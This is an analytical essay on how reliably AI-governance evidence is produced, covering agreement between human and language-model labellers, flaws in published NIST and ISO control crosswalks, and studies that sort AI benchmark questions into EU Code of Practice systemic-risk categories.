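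People also disagree when they label AI incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports that three of the researchers who developed its taxonomy of AI security incidents labelled five incidents and scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Five incidents are too few to put much weight on these numbers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes repeated attempts to improve the definitions, examples and procedures for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm taxonomy. The changes reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

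### Language models as coders

Language models can label thousands of records cheaply, and they sometimes agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled the same 300 records as two human annotators. Its kappa was 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, compared with 0.76 between the two people.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show the model was more accurate than the people. When two people disagree about whether a label applies, any third coder who answers yes or no has to side with one of them. On conflict of interest protections, for example, the model's kappa was 0.85 with one person and 0.21 with the other. Even a model that followed the people wherever they agreed, and picked a side at random elsewhere, would agree with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

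In Hamer and colleagues' study, two researchers judged 150 pairs and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as they did on 82% of the pairs. Whether this is good depends on how many pairs the researchers linked. If they linked 18%, a program that always answered "no" would have done equally well.

In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) report both raw agreement and kappa. They tested eight small language models that run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. The models judged whether three organisations' security policies covered the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an information security standard. Certified auditors had already assessed the same policies.

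| Model | Agreement with auditors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.7% | 0.53 |
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 76.3% | 0.46 |
| Granite 3.3 | 76.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 | 71.3% | 0.31 |
| Mistral | 65.6% | 0.11 |

The auditors had found that the policies covered 169 of the 279 controls across the three organisations. A program that always answered "covered" would have agreed with them 61% of the time, and Mistral did only slightly better. The lowest kappa among the eight models was 0.04. Larger models would probably do better, though size alone didn't determine the ranking of these eight. Phi-4, the largest at 14 billion parameters, had a kappa of only 0.16.

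The prompt contained both the requirement and passages from the policy, and many models mistook the requirement for part of the policy. Gemma 3n's output, for example, listed data masking (hiding sensitive values) as part of a policy when it appeared only in the requirement. Such false coverage would be easy to miss because the model's explanation uses the right terms. The models' confidence scores were little help in catching these errors. They were typically 90 or 95 when the verdict was that a policy conformed and 30 when it was that it didn't, so they added little information to the verdict.

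Even perfect agreement with these auditors would have limited meaning, because they judged only whether the written policies covered the controls, not whether anyone followed the policies. Each organisation also seems to have had only one auditor, so we don't know how often two auditors would have agreed.

### The same order but different scores

Some assessments need a score instead of a yes or no. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 technology and security professionals and five language models to rate from 0 to 10 the risk behind each of a business partner's answers to 18 security questions. Each question corresponded to one of the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures.

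The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The correlation between the two sets of average ratings was 0.81, so the two groups mostly agreed about which answers were more worrying. But correlation ignores differences in level. If one assessor always gave a rating three points below another's, their correlation would be 1, although their ratings would often fall on different sides of a pass mark.

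The models also differed from one another, with average ratings ranging from 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5. When the partner said that its software inventory was about 85% complete and that staff updated it by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the risk at 5.8 and Claude Opus 4.1 rated it at 3.2, while the professionals' average was 5.5. A company could therefore get a noticeably different result by changing models, even with the same evidence and instructions.

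Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. They may be right, but the study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, and the professionals disagreed a lot among themselves (the standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44). Senior staff and specialists gave an average rating of 3.87, which was 0.75 higher than everyone else's average of 3.12. ChatGPT's average of 2.92 was only 0.20 below that of the less senior group. All five models date from 2025, so the specific scores are probably out of date.

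### Checking a model's links against a published table

Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, let a language model propose links between standards but use ordinary software to approve them. The software accepts a link only if both requirements exist, the relationship type is on an approved list, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags every other link as a probable hallucination.

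This should catch invented control numbers, but the software can't distinguish a mistaken link from a correct one that NIST left out. It also can't detect an error in NIST's own table.

Of seven links that Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues made by hand between NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, four matched NIST's references exactly. The other three led to different controls in the same ISO family, which the team doesn't count as errors. That seems fair for finding related passages, but it may not be for a compliance claim, because two controls in the same family can require different evidence. Seven links are also too few to estimate an error rate.

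### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

A model's ratings can also vary between runs. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times in separate conversations and describe the results as consistent, but they publish only the averages. At least some ratings must have changed, since DeepSeek's average for the question about hardware inventories was 0.6, which five identical whole-number ratings can't produce. Changes of about a point would matter little on most questions but could matter near a pass mark.

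Negi and colleagues set their models to always choose the most likely next word, which should make the answers nearly repeatable. They repeated 98 runs to check this, but don't report how many answers changed. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues included a way to measure how stable a model's proposed links are, but don't report a result either. So these studies provide much better evidence about differences between models than about differences between runs of the same model.

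A common solution is to run a model several times and take a vote. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares the risks developers expect with the harms news reports describe, used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This works well for occasional mistakes but not for frequent ones. If the runs are independent, a wrong category that the model assigns in 20% of runs is kept only about 10% of the time, but one that it assigns in 80% of runs is kept about 90% of the time.

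Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, including in its habitual errors. Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Lambros and Wilson used three models from different companies, and the vector database category still had a precision of 13%. People have to check a sample of the labels to find such errors. This also applies to studies like Bench-2-CoP, which uses a language model to sort benchmark questions into legal risk categories. The sample should include enough items from each rare category, because a random sample of 300 labels will contain only about three from a category that makes up 1% of the labels.

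## Published control crosswalks, read line by line

Two mappers can agree on every link and still produce a misleading table if they link controls that only share a topic. Such a table doesn't show whether an organisation that meets one control also meets the other. NIST had this problem with its security standards years before it published anything on AI risk, and changed its method as a result.

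### From similar topics to equivalent results

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal information systems. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. NIST publishes tables to help organisations that follow one of them work out how much of the other they have already covered.

In its older tables, NIST linked two controls if their main topics were similar. After ISO revised its standard in 2013, NIST adopted a stricter criterion. It now asked, in both directions, whether carrying out one control satisfies the intent of the other. NIST explained when it released the draft tables in 2014 that linked controls should produce "an equivalent information security posture". NIST's *Errata Update for Special Publication 800-53, Revision 4* (2015) contains the final tables.

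NIST puts an asterisk next to an ISO control that doesn't fully satisfy the NIST control it is mapped to. In NIST's example, its control PM-10, on authorising systems to operate, has three parts: designating people for specific roles and responsibilities, tracking the security of systems through the authorisation process, and making that process part of the organisation's wider risk management. ISO control A.6.1.1, which requires an organisation to define and allocate all its information security responsibilities, covers only the first part. Without the asterisk, the mapping would suggest that meeting A.6.1.1 is enough to meet PM-10.

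The table has rows for 240 active NIST controls. For 109 of them (45%), it lists ISO controls without an asterisk. Another 27 (11%) have an asterisk. The remaining 104 (43%), including penetration testing and information system monitoring, are marked "None" because they have no ISO counterpart. Even if every entry without an asterisk is a full match, an organisation that meets the ISO standard has fully covered fewer than half of the NIST controls.

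An asterisk shows that something is missing, but not what. NIST explains the gap for PM-10 in its introduction, but for other rows a reader usually has to compare the two texts. The texts can also differ in rows without an asterisk. In the same introduction, NIST notes that ISO treats information flow control more narrowly, as a matter of connected networks, yet the row for that control (AC-4) has no asterisk. The row lists four ISO controls, which NIST may have decided are sufficient together, but the table doesn't show whether an organisation needs all four.

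The note at the top of the ISO-to-NIST table contains an error. An asterisk in this table should mark a NIST control that doesn't fully satisfy the ISO one, but the note repeats the first table's wording, about ISO controls that don't fully satisfy NIST ones. The row for A.6.1.1 lists PM-10 without an asterisk, so anyone who follows the note would conclude that A.6.1.1 fully satisfies PM-10, which is the mistake that NIST's example warns against.

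NIST acknowledges that the mapping is partly subjective and tells organisations not to rely on the tables alone. It has kept this warning for the current edition of the catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The catalogue's web page has mappings to the 2022 version of the ISO standard and advises, "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables".

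### Seventy-two rows without a blank

Microsoft's crosswalk from NIST's AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001 has no asterisks or other marks to show which matches are only partial. NIST checks how such tables represent its own framework, but does not require them to represent the other document accurately. Microsoft's table uses the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published version, and lists the ISO entries by title only. ISO sells the standard, so checking a match against the full text costs money.

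The table in NIST's collection has about 280 links between 72 NIST subcategories and entries in the ISO standard. Four subcategories have one link and the other 68 have several. Some ISO entries have no link. For example, Clause 4.2, on the needs and expectations of interested parties, appears in no row, and the table doesn't list such omissions.

Some of the links are hard to defend as evidence. Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to keep an inventory of AI systems. The table links it to all five ISO entries on resources, which cover resource documentation, data, tools, computing and staff. A company could document all of these for the three AI systems it knows about without discovering that another department has bought a fourth. NIST was stricter about a similar requirement in its security catalogue. The control for an inventory of information systems has "None" in the ISO column, even though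 ISO/IEC 27001 has a control called "Inventory of assets".

Govern 1.7 is about decommissioning AI systems safely. The table links it only to the ISO control titled "AI system operation and monitoring". Monitoring may show that a company should retire a system, but it doesn't provide a procedure for doing so safely, including what happens to the system's data and to software that depends on it. The full ISO text may cover more than the title suggests, but the table doesn't show this.

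The ISO entry most relevant to safety tests is probably B.6.2.4, "AI system verification and validation", in Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the standard's 38 controls. Twelve NIST subcategories link to it, including Measure 2.6, on safety. But Measures 2.7 (security), 2.10 (privacy) and 2.11 (fairness) don't, although all three involve evaluating or examining the system. Measure 2.11 links only to two entries on assessing a system's impact on people and society.

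Suppose a company files its red-team exercises and bias benchmarks under verification and validation, then uses the table to find evidence for NIST's framework. It would find none of those tests for Measure 2.7 or Measure 2.11, which would be a false gap. The table's seven links for Measure 2.7 also include "AI roles and responsibilities", so the company could cite a document about who does what as evidence that it had evaluated the system's security, which would be false coverage.

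The table also contains clerical errors:

- Govern 5.2 appears twice, with different links each time.
- Map 1.4, on business value, leads to "B.2.2 Customers". Elsewhere in the table B.2.2 is the entry on AI policy, and the entry on customers is B.10.4.
- Govern 3.2, on human oversight, leads to "B.3.2 Management review inputs", which combines the number of the entry on roles with the title of clause 9.3.2.

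A person might notice these mistakes and work out what Microsoft meant, but compliance software probably wouldn't. A program that matches entries by number would return different requirements from one that matches them by title.

A commercial mapping of the same two documents gives a very different result. According to *AI governance*, a page from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, ISO/IEC 42001 already provides evidence for 34 of 72 NIST requirements. The figure is the vendor's own, so it is weak evidence about the true overlap. But the difference between 34 and 72 suggests how much the count depends on whether a link means "related to" or "evidence for".

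### Rows that cover too much

NIST also lists crosswalks from its AI framework to three other documents. NIST (2023) covers AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. The other two, both from INCITS, cover ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. The table below compares all four crosswalks, none of which records how the linked entries relate to each other.

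| Target document | Rows | One link | Several links | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 72 subcategories | 4 | 68 | 0 |
| AI Verify | 19 categories | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 19 categories | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 4 functions | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Although broad rows make matches easy to find, those matches are hard to use. In the AI Verify table, a single row covers Measure 2, whose 13 subcategories deal with matters as different as security, fairness and environmental impact. The row leads to entries under 11 of AI Verify's 12 headings. A company with a good result on AI Verify's security entries could not tell from this row which subcategories the result supports.

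Joining tables can make a mapping look more detailed than it is. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links groups of controls in ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify, and all five ISO controls on resources share one AI Verify entry, 12.1. Joining this to Microsoft's table links Govern 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, to 12.1. NIST's direct table also contains 12.1, but only as one of many entries for the whole of Govern 1, which has seven subcategories. The joined link looks more precise than the direct one, but it can be produced without anyone comparing the inventory requirement with 12.1.

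The ISO/IEC 23894 table is the least detailed but has the most useful notes. INCITS shows whether all or only some of the sub-clauses under a heading apply. It also names a clause, on communication and consultation, that has no counterpart in NIST's framework. Readers of the other three tables have to find such omissions themselves.

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves eight categories blank, including all four under the manage function. This is reasonable because ISO/IEC 42005 is about assessing impacts, whereas the manage function is largely about responding to risks. The blanks show a company that has carried out an impact assessment where it will need other evidence. Like Microsoft's table, this one uses a draft of the ISO standard, so a careful reader would check it against the published text.

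### What a label or a sentence adds

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate catalogue of security and AI controls, and labels each link with a set relation from the guide by Scarfone and colleagues. In the clauses on organisational context and leadership, every link is either "intersects with" or "subset of", and none is "equal". The clause on leadership and commitment has 19 links, 18 of which are "intersects with".

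An intersection label doesn't show which part the two entries share, so most of these labels add little to a plain link. Each link also has a strength score, but it repeats the label in these clauses, where every intersection scores 5 and every subset scores 10.

The subset links are easier to check because they are stronger claims. The crosswalk records four ISO clauses (4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.1) as subsets of a control called AAT-01, which requires policies and practices for managing AI risks to be in place, transparent and effective. If these labels are correct, a company that meets AAT-01 has also met all four clauses. But clause 4.2 covers the needs and expectations of interested parties, and a company could presumably have effective risk policies without studying what all those parties expect. The mapper may have meant only that the clauses belong under the same heading, which would be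 close to the criterion NIST abandoned in its security tables.

A written explanation can be more useful than a label. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares NIST's AI framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and has a column for notable similarities and differences. On decommissioning, it says that NIST emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting systems down safely, whereas the Japanese guidelines focus on what to disclose to stakeholders after a system is no longer in use. A company that has made those disclosures can see from this that it still needs a shutdown procedure. Microsoft's crosswalk gives only the title of an ISO entry for the same NIST subcategory.

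In the row on adversarial attacks, both documents tell organisations to consider them, but NIST also suggests red-team testing. A company could therefore follow the Japanese guidance on this point without running a test, which a plain link would not show.

Only six of the 39 topics in the crosswalk have explanations like these. The other 33 are marked "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means only that there is no major conceptual difference. One of the 33 is governance, which covers all 19 of NIST's govern subcategories. A detailed comparison of that many requirements would probably find something to report.

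### Dhiman's objection

Dhiman argued in August 2026 that tables of controls hide differences in the purpose and structure of the documents, so even a carefully written table can imply that the documents are interchangeable when they aren't. Adding more labels and notes to the tables would not fully answer this argument.

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. A table that puts them side by side doesn't show which entries a company may choose to ignore. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law.

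The documents also govern different things. The Act covers particular AI systems, NIST covers risk-management activities, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers a whole organisation's processes. In Microsoft's row for Measure 2.7, for example, NIST asks for an evaluation of a particular system's security. Several of the linked ISO entries are about the organisation's roles, policies and objectives, so a company could satisfy them and still run an insecure system.

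Finally, the three frameworks define risk differently. Under the Act, a credit-scoring system is high-risk because credit scoring is on a list of high-risk uses. NIST expects the organisation to measure the risk in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 expects it to assess risk and keep reducing it. A credit-scoring system with excellent test results might have a low measured risk but would still be high-risk under the Act. A table that links "risk assessment" to "risk management system" would not show these differences. Dhiman recommends recording the three verdicts separately instead of combining them.

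The argument is strongest for crosswalks that include the Act. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary, and both leave the organisation to assess its own risks, so the main difference between them is what they govern. Many of the bad links in Microsoft's table have simpler causes. For example, it pairs an inventory of systems with a record of resources, which are different things whatever the legal status of the two documents.

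Dhiman proposes a replacement with five layers (purpose, what is governed, risk, controls and evidence) and eight areas of governance, such as data and human oversight. The proposal is conceptual, and Dhiman acknowledges that no field study or controlled experiment has validated it. Dhiman suggests a test that would be fairly simple to design. It would apply the method to a set of real AI systems and compare the amount of duplicated work and the number of gaps found with those from running three separate programmes.

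The proposal may also have some of the problems it is meant to solve. Its table of eight areas is much less detailed than Microsoft's. The row for robustness, accuracy and security links one article of the Act to several of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI and to "Annex A lifecycle and security controls". It does not list the controls or show how they relate. The layers would help only if a company recorded them for each link, which would take far more work than copying the table.

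### A guide to reading, or a claim about evidence

Defenders of crosswalks can reply that many of these tables were never meant to prove anything. NIST's list includes a crosswalk to two ISO documents on AI life cycles and applications, which is meant to show what they have in common with NIST's framework and where the framework could inform their readers. If a table is only a guide to reading, a bad link wastes only a few minutes. By that standard, Microsoft's row for Govern 1.6 is fine, because someone building an inventory of AI systems would probably learn something from ISO's guidance on documenting resources.

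A strict table, by contrast, can be a poor reading guide. NIST's security table lists "None" for the control on monitoring information systems, although ISO/IEC 27001 has a group of controls under the heading "Logging and monitoring". The table also lists "None" for penetration testing, although the ISO standard has a control on testing the security of systems. Both entries may be right if the question is whether the ISO controls are sufficient, but they would mislead someone who only wanted to find related text.

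Publishers therefore need to state which of these purposes a table serves. NIST does this in the same appendix for a third table, which links its catalogue to the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It calls the table an "informal correspondence" and a starting point for further analysis, and says it isn't intended to determine whether the controls satisfy the requirements fully, partially or not at all. Microsoft could put the same statement at the top of its AI crosswalk without changing any of the links.

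Some descriptions of the AI tables claim more than this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the AI Verify table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other. The table is too coarse to serve as such a guide. For example, it links Govern 4, on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, to everything in AI Verify's sections on safety and fairness. A company can't tell from this row which of those entries would help it meet Govern 4, or what else it would have to do.

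The better argument for crosswalks is that they let an organization reuse evidence. In Dhiman's example, a bank with a credit-scoring system uses one set of documents for its ISO certificate, its internal risk management and the EU AI Act. The set includes descriptions of the model, tests of its bias and performance, logs of its decisions and an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Repeating the same bias test for each of the three uses would be wasteful.

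This works because collecting evidence is separate from judging it. The bank can store one test report and let three assessors read it against three sets of criteria. If the crosswalk links the report to the wrong control, an assessor who reads it will probably notice. The arrangement fails when assessors accept the link as evidence without reading the report. Dhiman sometimes comes close to this. In the example of software that prioritises medical scans, Dhiman treats documentation that the radiologist remains the decision-maker as "discharging" the Act's article on human oversight. The documentation is relevant, but someone still has to check whether it covers everything the article requires.

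Shared evidence also leaves a lot of work to do. Going by NIST's security table, an organisation that already meets ISO/IEC 27001 would need more evidence for at least 131 of the 240 NIST controls, counting the blanks and the asterisks. For AI, the Art of Service counts 17 of 43 EU AI Act requirements for which ISO/IEC 42001 provides evidence. If that is roughly right, a certified company could save considerable effort and still have more than half of the requirements left. The count doesn't measure how much effort each requirement takes, so the saving in time or money could be larger or smaller than 17 of 43.

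Evidence about one component may not apply to the whole system either. NIST warns that a security product can satisfy the Common Criteria even if the larger system containing it does not. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model faces the same problem if it includes the supplier's test results in its own evidence.

PM-10 shows how a shared evidence base could avoid false coverage. A company would give each of the control's three parts its own line instead of recording the whole control in one. It would put the list of responsibilities it prepared for ISO/IEC 27001 next to the part on designating people for roles, and leave the other two lines empty until it had evidence for them.

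## What AI benchmarks cover when sorted into legal risk categories

A company that gives each part of a control its own line will leave some lines empty, either because it hasn't run the right test or because no public test exists. To find out which tests exist, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into the risk categories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and counted the questions in each. They found more than 100,000 questions on hallucination (presenting false information as fact), but almost none on the dangerous abilities that worry the Code's drafters most. This pattern is probably right for the benchmarks they studied, but some of the counts behind it would be badly misleading in a compliance document.

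### How the questions got their labels

Prandi and colleagues looked at which benchmarks five large developers report in their public documents. They left out coding and mathematics tests because they judged that these had little to do with safety, and chose five of the others. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, to see whether it matched the Code better.

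| Benchmark | Questions | What it asks about | Most common label | Share of questions with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Academic and professional exam subjects | Hallucination | 77% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social stereotypes | Discriminatory bias | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning | Hallucination | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | Unreliable performance | 73% |
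| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Very hard expert questions | Unreliable performance | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Common misconceptions | Hallucination | 93% |

The figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU is far larger than the benchmark's test set, which has about 14,000. It matches the full download, which includes about 99,800 training questions taken from other datasets. If the figure comes from the full download, about half of the corpus consists of questions on which developers don't report scores.

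The team labeled questions using 22 categories from the Code, and a question could have several labels. Thirteen of the categories are capabilities, meaning things a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The other nine are propensities, meaning things it tends to do, such as hallucinating.

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the team used it to label the entire corpus. Judged against the experts' labels, 22% of its capability labels in the sample were wrong.

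| Category | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing text, images, audio and other media | Capability | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ability | Capability | 17 |
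| Acting autonomously | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | Capability | 0 |
| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

The paper's abstract gives averages across the six benchmarks of 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. Many questions have more than one label, so the other categories are not limited to the remaining 7%. Bias alone averages 17.2%, which brings the total for the three to 110%.

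Prandi and colleagues warn that several of the larger counts are weak evidence. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination questions only because the researchers treat a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Most of the questions on processing different media are plain text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The 813 questions on misalignment with human intent are mostly philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

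The language model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and gave that label to no question in the other five benchmarks. This looks like an error. Expert exam questions can test a model's knowledge, but it is hard to see how three quarters of them could reveal a tendency to do harm. The same exam has exactly 1,852 labels for hallucination, which suggests a fault in the labelling or the data processing. Prandi and colleagues take the number at face value and credit the exam with anticipating future risks. The expert sample would probably not have exposed the problem, because it had only 30 questions from this exam. Even if the label was wrong every time, the overall agreement would have fallen only slightly.

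### How manipulation reached 88.2%

The Code names four systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It has no table linking these risks to the capabilities and propensities, so Prandi and colleagues made one. They reasoned about which capabilities and propensities could combine to cause each harm, then added up the labels.

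| Systemic risk | Labels counted | Share of the corpus | Labels for the ability closest to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 for evading oversight |

The first row shows how a crosswalk can produce false coverage on a large scale. Hallucination and bias make up 94% of the row's labels. 642 questions, or 0.3% of the corpus, are labelled as testing manipulation, persuasion or deception.

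The final Code, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A wrong answer to a chemistry question involves no strategy and no target. The two are still arguably linked, since false information can be used to manipulate people, and the Code mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. But the link is at most supportive, in the terms of Scarfone and colleagues. A model that never hallucinated could be very good at manipulation, perhaps better than one that kept making obvious mistakes.

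Adding up the label counts also counts some questions twice. In BBQ, for example, the counts for the five labels in the manipulation row add up to 59,818, although the benchmark has 58,492 questions. The counts for each benchmark imply that between 80% and 89% of the corpus has at least one of the five labels. Double counting therefore matters much less here than the decision to count hallucination and bias as manipulation.

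The other three rows have the same problem on a smaller scale. The philosophy questions account for 813 of the 844 labels for loss of control. Lawlessness accounts for 1,353 of the 1,595 labels for cyber offence, and most of those come from MMLU, probably from its law exams. The CBRN row includes 1,857 labels for the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and nearly all of them are the doubtful ones from Humanity's Last Exam. The Code's examples of that tendency are manipulation and deception, so these labels would fit better in the manipulation row. Without them, the CBRN share falls from 1.7% to 0.8%.

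The low percentages therefore can't show which of these three risks has better tests. Someone who used the table to decide where to commission new benchmarks would be comparing mostly philosophy and law questions. The column with the closest abilities is a better guide, and it shows very little for any of the four risks.

### Whether the 17 weapons questions are real

Very small counts are unreliable when a language model has labelled nearly 200,000 questions. The model labelled 17 questions as CBRN, but all of them could be mistakes, because an error rate of 0.01% would produce about 19 false CBRN labels.

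The agreement figures can't rule this out. A sample of 597 questions, drawn the way the team drew it, would include one of the 17 only about one time in twenty. The capability kappa depends mostly on common categories, and processing different media alone accounts for 81% of all capability labels. If 22% of capability labels in the full corpus are wrong, as in the sample, that is about 2,600 errors. The four rarest capabilities that had any questions (CBRN, cyber, autonomy and the ability to reason about itself) have 64 labels between them, so a small fraction of those errors could account for all 64.

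The model may also have missed relevant questions. In the expert sample, it found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned, but the rate for CBRN could be much lower. Someone could check this by reading the 64 questions in an afternoon, then searching the exam subjects closest to weapons and hacking for others the model missed.

The zeros are more trustworthy, because a zero can be wrong only if the labelling missed relevant questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros for capabilities would hold even with a good deal of labelling error. The design of the tests supports this, since a single question with a fixed answer can hardly show whether a model would copy itself to another computer or hide its actions from the people supervising it.

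### Tests outside the six benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks made some of these gaps almost certain. Most of the six test knowledge or reasoning, and MMLU, for example, was not designed to test whether a model could escape human control. The study excluded tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, although OpenAI and Anthropic report results on both. SecureBio's questions may not have been available to the team, but they could have added to the 17 on CBRN. Leaving out coding tests helps explain the zero for automating AI research, because software engineering is a large part of that research.

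Developers also run dangerous-capability tests that aren't among the standard public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and name METR and Apollo Research as organisations that carry out such work, but they reply that these evaluations are often confidential, so outsiders can't use them to hold a company to account. They formally conclude only that current public benchmarks aren't enough "on their own" to show that a company has assessed the Code's risks. The evidence supports that conclusion, but not the paper's broader statement that no standard method exists for detecting these abilities. Six benchmarks are also a small part of the field. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks.

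That review finds that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be. Counting questions also ignores severity, since a question about a rude joke and one about a nerve agent each add one to the total.

Even ten thousand multiple-choice questions on weapons wouldn't meet the Code's requirements for the full assessment before a model's release. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. They should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

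One part of the Code lets a provider treat a new model as similarly safe to an accepted older one, and skip the independent external evaluation, if the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities and there is no other sign of greater risk. The gap that Prandi and colleagues found could do the most harm here. If a provider used only general knowledge tests, the comparison could miss an increase in the new model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

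### Categories that moved between drafts

The 22 categories in *Bench-2-CoP* differ slightly from the final Code's 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The Code separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, which the paper combines, and includes capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, which the paper leaves out. Prandi and colleagues may have worked from a late draft.

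The lack of a rights category matters because the corpus has 56,249 questions on bias, and they don't clearly fit any of the four systemic risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the four risks barely cover fundamental rights, and only under harmful manipulation. That may be why the bias questions were assigned to harmful manipulation.

The bias questions would have fit better under an earlier version of the code, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which included large-scale illegal discrimination among its five selected systemic risks. If Prandi and colleagues had counted bias there, the share for manipulation would have been 59% rather than 88%, with the same questions and labels. The second draft also treated the ability to process different media as part of a model's configuration and context, not as a capability. Moving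 that category would have removed four fifths of the capability labels in the corpus.

A company that keeps an old coverage table after a law changes could report a large improvement or decline without running a new test. To compare results across drafts of the law, it would have to keep the original labels and remap them to the new risks.

### What the 2026 audits add

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted benchmarks into the same four risks more selectively in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026). They linked each benchmark to particular harms, linked those harms to the Code's risks, and kept only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, which left 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. One item is a request to build an AI system that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. This is much closer to the Code's definition of manipulation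 than an exam question is, but it measures whether the model agrees to help, not how persuasive the propaganda would be.

All four risks have some tests in this collection, but the coverage is uneven. Two language models both graded 12,039 responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. These figures leave out questions with fixed answers, so they are only a rough guide. Emmerson and colleagues say that the mapping isn't definitive and that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under each risk.

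The researchers also rewrote the test items, partly because models may have seen the published versions in training. A human rater then compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The share was 96% for items on loss of control but only 67% for items on manipulation. Among simple paraphrases of manipulation items, it was four out of eight. These samples are small and there was only one rater. But if rewording can change what a manipulation item tests, the original benchmark's label isn't enough to show what a modified version covers.

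Emmerson and colleagues publish the results on a public dashboard where readers can trace each grade back to its benchmarks. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. They state that the dashboard doesn't certify that any model complies with the law, but a reader who sees only a letter grade next to "harmful manipulation" could easily assume that it does.

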